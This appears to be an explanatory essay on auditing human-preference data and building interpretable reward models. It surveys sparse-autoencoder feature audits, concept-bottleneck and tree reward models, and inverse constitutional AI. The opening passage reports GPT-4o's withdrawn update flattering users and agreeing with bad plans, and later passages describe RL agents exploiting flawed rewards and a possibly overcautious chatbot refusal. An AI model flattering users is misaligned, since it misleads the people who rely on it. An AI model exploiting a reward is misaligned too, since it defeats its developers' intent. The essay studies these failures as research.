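The company watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a fault lasting only a few days could reach a very large number of people.

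OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let users choose among personalities. That choice could work against the other measures, because a user who enjoys flattery may well choose a flattering personality.

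### A written norm that nobody compared with the learned one

The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI already had a readable statement of the norm it wanted, but it had none of the norm the model had learned from the update. If an analyst had compared the replies users liked with those they disliked and written "Users reward agreement, even with bad plans," anyone who knew the Model Spec would have seen the conflict.

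It is less certain that this would have stopped the release. The company already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so a general warning might have changed little. The thumbs signal was only one of several, and a description of it would not have shown how the finished model behaved. The main benefit would have been giving the testers something specific to check. For example, they could have described the same bad plan twice, once as a user who loves it and once as a user who doubts it, and counted how often the model agreed with both. A finding that the new version agreed with both users twice as often as the old one would have been much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off.

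Almost everything known about the causes comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story was told, although its second account is frank about the company's mistakes. The public could see the flattery directly, and OpenAI's description of its tests and its decision is detailed enough to take seriously. The role of the thumbs signal is less well established. Measuring it would require training the update again without that signal and comparing the two models, and neither account reports such an experiment. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the one that replaced it. Researchers who want to know what kinds of responses get high ratings therefore need data they can examine themselves.

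## Audits of preference data: finding the features that ratings favour

The ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery are not public, but several large collections of ratings for chatbot replies are. Most consist of pairwise comparisons, too many for anyone to read. A reward model fitted to them can predict which reply people will choose, but it doesn't show why. Researchers can test their own guesses, such as that people prefer longer replies, but this only finds preferences that somebody has already thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for features without starting from such guesses and describes each one in a short phrase.

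### From two replies to a named feature

The method first uses a language model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Subtracting reply B's embedding from reply A's gives a list that represents how the two replies differ, but readers can't interpret any of its numbers.

A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a more readable form. It is a small network that turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, keeps an average of about four per pair, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds an approximation of the original list from those it kept. Training makes this approximation as close to the original as possible. Because the network has so few features, each one comes to represent a difference that recurs in many pairs. A feature's sign shows which reply has more of it. If reply A contains a bulleted list and reply B refuses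 the request, a "list" feature might be +2 and a "refusal" feature −1.5, with almost all the others at 0.

At this point the features are only numbered. To name one, the team gives a language model five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and asks what distinguishes the replies. They do this five times with different pairs, then test each proposed name on 300 new pairs. For each pair, another language model marks whether the name fits reply A better (+1), reply B better (−1) or neither (0). The team keeps the name whose marks correlate best with the feature's actual values, and drops the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

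People's choices come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen, γ does the same for length, and α accounts for a general tendency to choose reply A.

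The formula includes length because raters in many datasets prefer longer replies. Suppose raters don't care about bulleted lists, but 100 extra words raise a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If replies with lists are usually 100 words longer, leaving length out of the formula would make lists appear to raise the chance of winning by 12 percentage points. With length included, γ accounts for the whole effect and β is near zero.

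### What a dataset is able to measure

The steps before the regression don't use the raters' choices, so they show which preferences a dataset could reveal. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between replies and "expressed preferences" for the features that predict people's choices.

Raters for PRISM and for Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built from their five-country survey, received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the replies in the two datasets vary in different features. PRISM took its replies from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies at a time with instructions to make their values diverse. These replies differ more in content, such as whether they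 mention the environment or recommend luxury. Developers could check how replies differ before paying for any labels.

### How much the features explain

The team measured prediction by AUC, as in the Moral Machine study. AUC here is the probability that the model gives reply A a higher chance of winning in a comparison that A won than in one that A lost, so guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features reached an average of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model built from a language model with 3 billion parameters.

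Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. Dividing the features' average improvement (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives about 65%. The 67% is probably the average of the seven datasets' separate percentages, which counts each dataset equally, however hard its choices are to predict. Those percentages vary a lot, from 93% for Chat Arena to 30% for HH-RLHF, with PRISM at 77%. Someone who read the features for HH-RLHF would miss most of what a reward model can learn from the same data.

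Some raters for Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing, but the method did not use these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore often concern things that raters noticed. However, the test did not check whether a rater's opinion of a feature matched the feature's effect on choices. For example, one rater loved the idea of a bohemian quarter, and the judge matched this to "recommends off-the-beaten-path options", a feature that makes replies less likely to be chosen in the dataset as a whole.

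Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated the names of 47 of the features that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 names clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They judged whether the names made sense, so an inaccurate name could still have been rated well.

### What raters favoured

The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results mostly concern taste and judgement. The table shows differences in win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

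| Dataset | Contents | A feature raters favoured | A feature raters disfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Arena | Website visitors compare two chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Conversations about values | Practical suggestions without ethical or philosophical reflection (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
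| PRISM | Conversations about contested topics | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Reddit | Comments with many and few upvotes | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons for safety | Long, reflective answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Mixed data for training an open model | Fluent, coherent language (+43) | Short, minimal reply (−34) |

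The figure for refusals compares pairs in which reply A refuses with pairs in which reply B does. Because the team shuffled the order of the replies, a gap of 31 points means that the refusing reply won about 34% or 35% of the time and the other reply about 65% or 66%. It doesn't mean that refusing lowers a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 19%.

Replies with the feature "short, minimal reply" did badly in several datasets even with length held constant. Raters may dislike a lack of detail more than the word count alone would suggest. Alternatively, the formula gives every extra word the same effect, but the first hundred words may matter much more than the fifth hundred. The feature would then pick up a length preference that the adjustment missed.

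Movva and colleagues point out that the results are correlations, and one of them is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, raters probably disliked the change of subject. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one reply recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand because sustainability should come first. The instruction to write replies with diverse values had put sustainability into conversations where nobody had asked about it. The autoencoder could not represent that a reply was off-topic, because it compares the two replies without looking at the question.

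A reward model, like a careless reader of preference data, can treat any mention of sustainability as bad. It may then mark down a good answer to a question about sustainable farming. Its predictions on the original data would not reveal the mistake, just as seeing a driver slow down near both children and a speed camera doesn't show which one was the reason.

### When ratings conflict

The team compared datasets by using a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chat Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Chat Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM raters disfavoured more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it. Chat Arena users voted against refusals,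 whereas HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF raters voted against replies that complied with harmful requests.

Developers often mix such datasets for training. If half the raters reward jokes and half penalise them equally, the preferences cancel out and the reward model learns to ignore jokes, which suits neither group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which the pooled preferences fit no reward function. Suppose three equally large groups rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, just as none could reproduce the choices of the people who compared kidney patients by tallying, so a larger network would not help.

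However, raters with the same values can produce opposite results in two datasets. The same person may enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike one in a conversation about abortion. A reward model that takes the question as input can learn both preferences, but we can't tell from an average over a whole dataset whether the ratings came from this person or from two people who disagree.

To measure disagreement within a dataset, the team estimated a separate β for each rater in Community Alignment who had labelled enough pairs. Raters differed most on prose versus lists. On average they strongly preferred lists, but about 18% preferred prose. Adjusting the predictions to each rater's taste on this one feature, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by as much as 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer can see exactly what the system is personalising and can exclude political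 features.

### Relabelling the refusals

Movva and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 Chat Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper's summary gives as "+37%". Performance on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

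The figure measures how often the reward model gives the acceptable reply the highest score out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The original model did far worse than that because it had learned to prefer unsafe replies. The corrected model still chose wrongly more than half the time. The experiment shows that a thousand labels can have a large effect on a reward model, and that the team could use the named feature to find the right ones. The team didn't train a chatbot with the corrected model, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would become 37% safer.

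Swapping the labels also overrules the people who gave them. Few people would object to this for many of the requests, but the strongest examples include a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, which one chatbot wrote and the other refused to write. Some people would consider that refusal overcautious, and the feature doesn't separate such cases from dangerous ones. Chat Arena's votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots, and with the labels swapped, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 Elo points.

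### Reward models that people can read

A reward model trained on audited data may still learn something the audit did not find, so other researchers have tried to make the reward model itself readable.

A concept bottleneck makes a model score a reply on named concepts and compute the reward from those scores alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and readability. The reward is a sum of the ten scores, with weights that depend on the question. Suppose one reply scores 2 for truthfulness and 1 for readability, and a second scores 1 and 4. For a question about drug doses, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give totals of 1.1 and 0.9, so the first reply wins. For a children's story, weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.7 and 2.1, so the second wins. Varying the weights is more realistic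 than fixing them, but a neural network chooses them, and a reader can only inspect them one question at a time.

Labelling every pair on ten concepts takes a lot of work, so the program requests the labels that it estimates will reduce its uncertainty most. It learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, and predicted preferences about equally well. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the preference data didn't come from people either, so the experiment didn't test the method with human raters. It also compared only ways of choosing labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the bottleneck. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such models are often less accurate than unreadable ones. Some designers recover the lost accuracy by adding unnamed features alongside the concepts, but then readers can't see everything that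 the verdict is based on.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used decision trees instead. At each branch, a small formula gives the probability of going left, and each path ends in a leaf with a reward. These probabilities change smoothly, so a computer can fit the whole tree to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. The fitted tree can either average the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by probability, or use only the most likely leaf. If a situation has an 80% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 20% chance of one worth 0, the first method gives a reward of 0.8 and the second gives 1. Only the second method lets a reader trace the reward to a few yes-or-no decisions.

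The team tested the method on CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulated evaluator wanted the pole upright and the cart within a certain stretch of track, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart reached the end of the track. The tree had only three branching points, and a reader could see that they depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. A program trained on this reward did perfectly from the usual starting position, but lasted only about 8 of the 200 steps when it started near the end of the track. A neural network fitted to the same comparisons had the same fault, but the team could see it only after training a program and changing the cart's starting position.

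Readability cost little on simple tasks and a lot on harder ones:

| Task and measure | Tree, single leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, steps out of 200 | 200 | 191 | 156 |
| Small grid of handwritten digits, % of best possible reward | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Larger grid of digits, % of best possible reward | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, game score | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
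| Beam Rider, game score | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

For the two Atari games, the table gives the better of two versions of the tree and averages the middle half of the runs. If all runs are averaged, the tree scores higher than the network on Breakout because of a few excellent runs. Even on the larger grid, Kalra and Brown found the tree hard to follow because it needed four levels of branches. In Beam Rider, sorting game images by the path they took through the tree still revealed a mistake. The tree gave no reward for a yellow flash, which appears when the player destroys an enemy but also when the player loses a life. Programs trained on this reward hid at the edge of the screen and never fired. Programs trained on the neural network's reward did the same, but nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the network.

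Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for text called SARM, which they describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They cut a language model off halfway through its layers, attached a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary web text, and made the reward a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. Their largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model almost twice its size. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features improved the model's performance. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison included no conventional models of their size, so it isn't clear whether making them readable lowered their scores.

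SARM shows that a reward model can be a weighted sum of features and still be accurate, but it has too many weights for anyone to read them all and predict its next score. The largest version has about 65,000 features, up to 192 of which are active for any one reply. A reader can still look up which features contributed most to a particular score, and a developer can change a single weight. Raising the weight of one safety feature increased the rewards for safe replies and left most other rewards unchanged.

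In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from only 256 features, half more common in preferred replies and half more common in rejected ones. With 1,000 labelled pairs, it matched or beat most conventional reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety. But it combines the feature values in a neural network with 512 hidden units, so a reader can see which features go into the reward but not how the model weighs them.

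### Probing a finished model

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as the reward for a word, from the activity inside a larger model, which it leaves unchanged. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) probed language models after RLHF, rather than reward models, to find out what the language models had learned from the feedback.

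In one experiment, the team rewarded small language models for positive words, using a dictionary in which people had scored words from −4 to +4, so the true reward for every word was known. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that RLHF had changed most, then fitted a probe to predict reward from the autoencoders' features. The probe's predictions barely correlated with the dictionary's scores (rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.09). For "precious", which the dictionary scores at 2.7, it predicted −0.81. It was much better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. In two other tasks, where it only had to distinguish rewarded from penalised kinds of text, its accuracy was at least 99.8%.

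A probe doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but its results can be hard to interpret. The low correlations could mean that the models never learned the exact scores, or that the probe was too simple to find them. The near-perfect accuracy is also ambiguous, because a language model can probably tell toxic text from polite text before it receives any feedback. Changing the model gives better evidence. When Marks and colleagues switched off the features that GPT-4 had classified as relevant to the task, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in a third.

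### Names that cover part of a feature

Audits, SARM and this kind of probe all rely on a language model to describe features, and a short description can leave out a lot. SARM has a feature called "Ethical considerations", but one of the three published passages that activate it is a polite offer to answer further questions. In the Reddit data, the feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises a reply's win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in some way that their descriptions omit.

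Chat Arena's refusal feature has the same problem. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of all pairs. So nearly half the time the feature is active, it must be responding to something else, perhaps a hesitant or evasive reply. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a feature's name as a starting point and reading pairs with high, medium and low values of the feature.

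Human checks of such features are encouraging but limited. In *Less is Enough* (2026), two annotators looked at 200 features that a language model had selected as relevant to reward modelling. They agreed that 85% were relevant and 6% were not, and the rest were unclear. But a relevant feature can still have a misleading name, and predictive accuracy won't reveal this. *Clarity* (2026) points out that a concept bottleneck can classify almost perfectly with very few active concepts even if none of them matches its name. *AnyBottle* (2026) warns that a bottleneck that imitates an unreadable model may also copy that model's bad shortcuts and present them under sensible names.

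### The part without a name

Longer lists of features would explain more of people's choices, but perhaps not all. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference anyone can put into words. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as upvotes for jokes, prizes for stories and acceptances of academic papers. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model that used only written criteria and computer checks with one that could also learn directly from the texts.

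The written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The team estimated the value of the criteria they had missed from how quickly new ones stopped turning up. For example, if the last search round improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and 20% of its proposals were new, the main part of the estimate is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.1 points. They then added an allowance for rare but valuable criteria.

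Spangher and colleagues' human annotators found that the remaining gap tended to appear when work was new, surprising or clearly written. Many readers care about these qualities but few can define them, though the team doesn't claim that nobody could put the missing knowledge into words. The team also found that a preference model lost more of this unwritten knowledge when they gave written criteria more weight. A developer who replaced a reward model with a readable list of criteria could therefore get chatbots that satisfy every item but write dull stories.

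The unexplained part can also contain preferences that are easy to describe but rare. A preference that matters in one pair out of a thousand can change a model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to learn one for it. Delphi's verdicts on genocide were a failure of this kind, which an average over everyday cases did not reveal. If a reward model has learned to favour dangerous advice in some rare situation, the audit will probably miss it, but that situation will come up thousands of times in a chatbot with millions of users.

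## Summarising preference data as written principles

Sparse-autoencoder audits describe preferences in short phrases, one feature at a time. A language model can instead write, in full sentences, the principles that raters seem to have followed. This reverses Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, people first write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model criticises and rewrites its own replies using principles drawn at random from the list. A model then judges which of two replies fits a principle better, and these judgements serve as the labels for reinforcement learning.

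*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats summarising preference data as a compression problem. Starting from preference labels, the method searches for a short list of principles with which a language model can reproduce as many of those labels as possible without seeing them.

### From labels to a list

The method works in four steps:

1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that...". One of the two standard prompts asks only for bad qualities, so that the candidates include unflattering explanations.
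2. A program groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group at random.
3. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair. It records a vote for the first reply, a vote for the second, or "not relevant".
4. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

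The later steps only select from the principles produced in the first step and never improve them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many candidates fitted only the pair they came from, such as one favouring replies that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The fourth step removes most such principles, but like the feature audits it also misses rare preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn against treating a harmless-looking list as evidence that the data contain no harmful preferences.

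### The first experiments

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on invented preferences and on AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs of replies, each labelled by four people. For AlpacaEval, they wrote the list of principles from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They compared a model that had the list with one that chose the better reply without it.

| Labels | Reproduced without a list | Reproduced with the list |
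|---|---|---|
| Invented: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Invented: truthful, helpful and polite replies | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, with every label reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, with every label reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The reversed labels show that a list can carry information, since the model's default judgments would have got most of them wrong. On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the model reproduced slightly more of them without any list, so a score of 68.5% with the list doesn't mean that the list explains 68.5% of the choices.

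Henneking and Beger found that a list of principles extracted from comparisons of harmful and harmless replies reproduced 60.7% of the labels, while a control list of irrelevant principles, about things like cats and dogs, reproduced 56.6%. Their improved method raised the score from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs with a clear difference in quality, but made practically no difference on the harmlessness data.

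The lists can still suggest explanations worth checking. In the PRISM data, people born in one region liked the model Mistral-7B more than other participants did. Findeis and colleagues wrote lists from 30 of this group's choices, and the lists suggested that the group liked concise replies. A model reproduced 77.2% of the 30 choices with these lists, 58.3% without a list and 50.0% with lists from a different group. The lists were tested on the same choices they were written from, because there were too few to set any aside. Several explanations may also fit a group's choices equally well, and the team warns that someone could pick the one that suits a prejudice.

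### From a list to a verdict

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when two of them conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "executor" for the procedure that turns a list into a verdict, and argues that a list has no definite accuracy until someone chooses an executor.

A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the label. A principle that applies to 40 of 200 pairs and matches the label on 30 of them has a coverage of 20% and an accuracy of 75%. The measure for a whole list of principles is reconstruction accuracy, the share of all pairs on which the executor's verdict matches the label, where guessing gives 50%.

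A language-model judge usually applies the principles by reading the list and both replies, then choosing the better reply. Alternatively, a majority vote chooses the reply that more principles favour, while a priority vote follows only the most accurate principle that applies.

Suppose two replies explain how to adjust a bicycle's brakes. Reply A has the more accurate instructions, while reply B is more detailed and uses bullet points. The list contains three principles:

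| Principle | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response with more accurate instructions | 80% | A |
| Select the response with more detail | 60% | B |
| Select the response that uses bullet points | 60% | B |

A majority vote chooses B by two to one, and a priority vote chooses A. If the principles make mistakes independently, and both replies were equally likely to win beforehand, A has about a 64% chance of winning. The first principle's vote gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1 for A, and the other two votes together give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for B. The combined odds are about 1.8 to 1 for A.

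But the priority vote isn't right in general. If four independent principles, each 60% accurate, favoured B, their combined odds would be about 5 to 1, enough to outweigh the first principle. If detailed replies nearly always have bullet points, though, those two votes are nearly one vote counted twice. The three sentences don't show which of these situations holds, so a reader of the list can't predict which reply a language-model judge would choose.

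### One list, different verdicts

Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters, using AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models. For each of the 18 combinations, they chose 30 principles that together gave the best majority vote on the training pairs, then gave the same list to different executors. They also tested refined principles, which a model had rewritten after seeing their mistakes. These are the average results on new pairs:

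| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

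With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave opposite verdicts on 26.6% of the pairs, although their accuracy differed by only 3.8 points. When the two executors disagree about a pair, exactly one of them matches the label, so the judge alone was right on about 15% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on about 11%. With the refined principles, these figures were about 11% and 10%. The two executors were then almost equally accurate but still disagreed on more than one pair in five, which their accuracy scores alone would not show.

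The majority vote using the original principles reproduced 69.5% of the labels on the training pairs, almost nine points more than on new pairs, so part of the principles' apparent fit was due to chance.

A decision tree is a poor way to write down how principles combine when the result depends on counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endings to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, this is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. A path can end in "A" only after it has found 15 votes for A, because with fewer the remaining votes could still give B the majority. The other 14 votes can go either way, so each such ending covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ combinations in which A wins. A priority vote among 29 principles needs only 59 endings. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to look like a ranking of principles, even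 if the raters were weighing many considerations together.

### What a principle means to different models

The executors described so far differ in how they combine votes, but models also differ in how they vote. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both rated an original principle as relevant, they chose the same reply 72.2% of the time. For refined principles the figure was 73.0%, though the paper's introduction mistakenly gives that figure for the original ones. A single model that applied the same principle twice chose the same reply both times in 80.5% of cases.

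Running a single model twice thus produces most of the disagreement seen between different models. It reverses almost one vote in five on the second run, even with the setting that should make its output most repeatable, and switching to another model adds about eight reversals per hundred votes. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for some of these additional reversals. Without it, average agreement on the original principles is about 75%, and the closest two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, reached 79.9%. Stronger models may well agree more often.

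However, more capable models don't necessarily agree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models of the time the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the replies. In one case, a parent had asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a chatbot supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because it contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the requirement of factual accuracy. Both readings of the Spec are reasonable. The questions were designed to set values against each other, so the models probably agree more often on ordinary questions.

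He and colleagues had five models check real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity among five models is a strict test, because even if each departed from a shared reading in just 10% of cases, independently of the others, all five would agree only 59% of the time. But for the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models were divided in more than 85% of the conversations, and occasional departures like these can't explain that much disagreement.

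Agreement between models doesn't prove that they apply the raters' standards. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. They did worse when its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' own conventions, such as marking an essay by the standard expected of language learners. On those criteria, all the language-model judges erred in the same direction. The study couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks.

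### How readable sentences can hide the rule

A person can understand every principle in a list and still be unable to predict the judge model's verdicts. They would also have to know which principle takes priority when two conflict, how the model applies words like "helpful" or "excessive", and what it does when no principle applies. Those decisions are part of the rule, but they are in the model's weights, not in the list. By contrast, once a person had scored a case, GenEth's conditions gave the same verdict no matter who applied them.

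Clifford and colleagues show how much the judge can contribute to a list's score. They had two models write lists of principles from the PRISM data and gave each list to a judge. DeepSeek's list favoured replies that express understanding of the user's concern and pay attention to relationships. GPT-4o-mini's list favoured replies that invite the user to say more, give advice about cash flow and don't mention past failures with a recipe. The lists had little in common, yet the judge reproduced 65.7% of the labels with one and 66.0% with the other. The team chose this example because the scores were so close, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a good score can't identify the principles that raters used.

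Advice about cash flow can be relevant to only a few conversations. For the rest, the judge probably used its default standard for a good reply, which would explain why such different lists scored similarly. Running the same judge without a list would show how much each list adds, but the comparison of executors doesn't include that test.

Deleting a principle from the list may not remove the preference it describes. Suppose raters favour long replies, and so does the judge that applies the list. If an editor deletes "select the more detailed response", the list will no longer show a bias towards length, but the judge will still favour longer replies whenever the other principles don't settle the choice. To detect this, the editor would have to test the edited list on pairs that differ mainly in length.

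*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in OpenAI's test for political bias in ChatGPT. The written criteria include "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions define differently. A judge model has to apply one definition to give a score, and someone who reads only the criteria and the score can't tell which one.

### What refinement fixes

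These problems may come from badly written principles, and the refined principles give this explanation some support. To produce them, Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and discarded those that rarely applied or were hardly better than chance. If a principle was right on 55–65% of the relevant pairs in most runs, a model rewrote it after seeing examples of its successes and failures.

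On AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, refinement raised the share of training pairs covered by the median principle from 3.8% to 34.2%. The judge's accuracy lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9. This improves readability, because anyone can check a count of votes, and counting with the refined principles is almost as accurate as using the judge.

However, the judge improved by only one point, well within the margin of error. Agreement between models about the votes hardly changed, and the models agreed slightly less often about whether a principle applied at all (80.9%, down from 82.8%). Rewriting made principles more accurate partly by adding exceptions. One refined principle is to give the most complete essential information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Raters may have judged that way, and particularists would expect such exceptions. But the judge must now also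 decide whether the detail obscures accuracy, and two people who approve of the principle could expect opposite verdicts on the same long reply.

He and colleagues tried to remove ambiguity from the rules. They had one model apply each rule under twelve interpretive strategies borrowed from law, such as reading it narrowly or according to its purpose, and then reworded the rule until the verdicts agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 on new conversations.

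Rewording can also change what a rule requires. The original rule on torture required replies to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new version only requires that they not "promote or condone" it. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but it's debatable whether it satisfies the original. This difference probably accounts for much of the improvement in consistency. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule no longer requires a chatbot to object when a user praises torture. He and colleagues accept that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author intended. They also tested rewording with only one model, so the test doesn't show that different models would agree about the new rules.

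Refining principles helps most when they are vague or irrelevant. It does less to settle what their words mean, and rewording one principle can't by itself determine how much weight to give the others.

### Reasons and rubrics

Raters' explanations of their choices could narrow the range of possible principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbot replies politely asked what this meant, and a rater preferred the longer one. A model that saw only the choice might infer that the rater liked detail. But the rater had written that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English.

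Bell and colleagues wrote five principles from such explanations and five from general statements about how AI should behave, which PRISM participants had made before talking to any chatbot. Of 51 people who compared this list with one from the inverse method, 41 preferred it for themselves. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness accompanied answers that favoured this list. These topics were much more common in the general statements than in the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations helped. When 50 other people rated single principles from the two lists, they showed no clear preference for either list. The survey measured people's approval of the lists but not how well they describe the labels.

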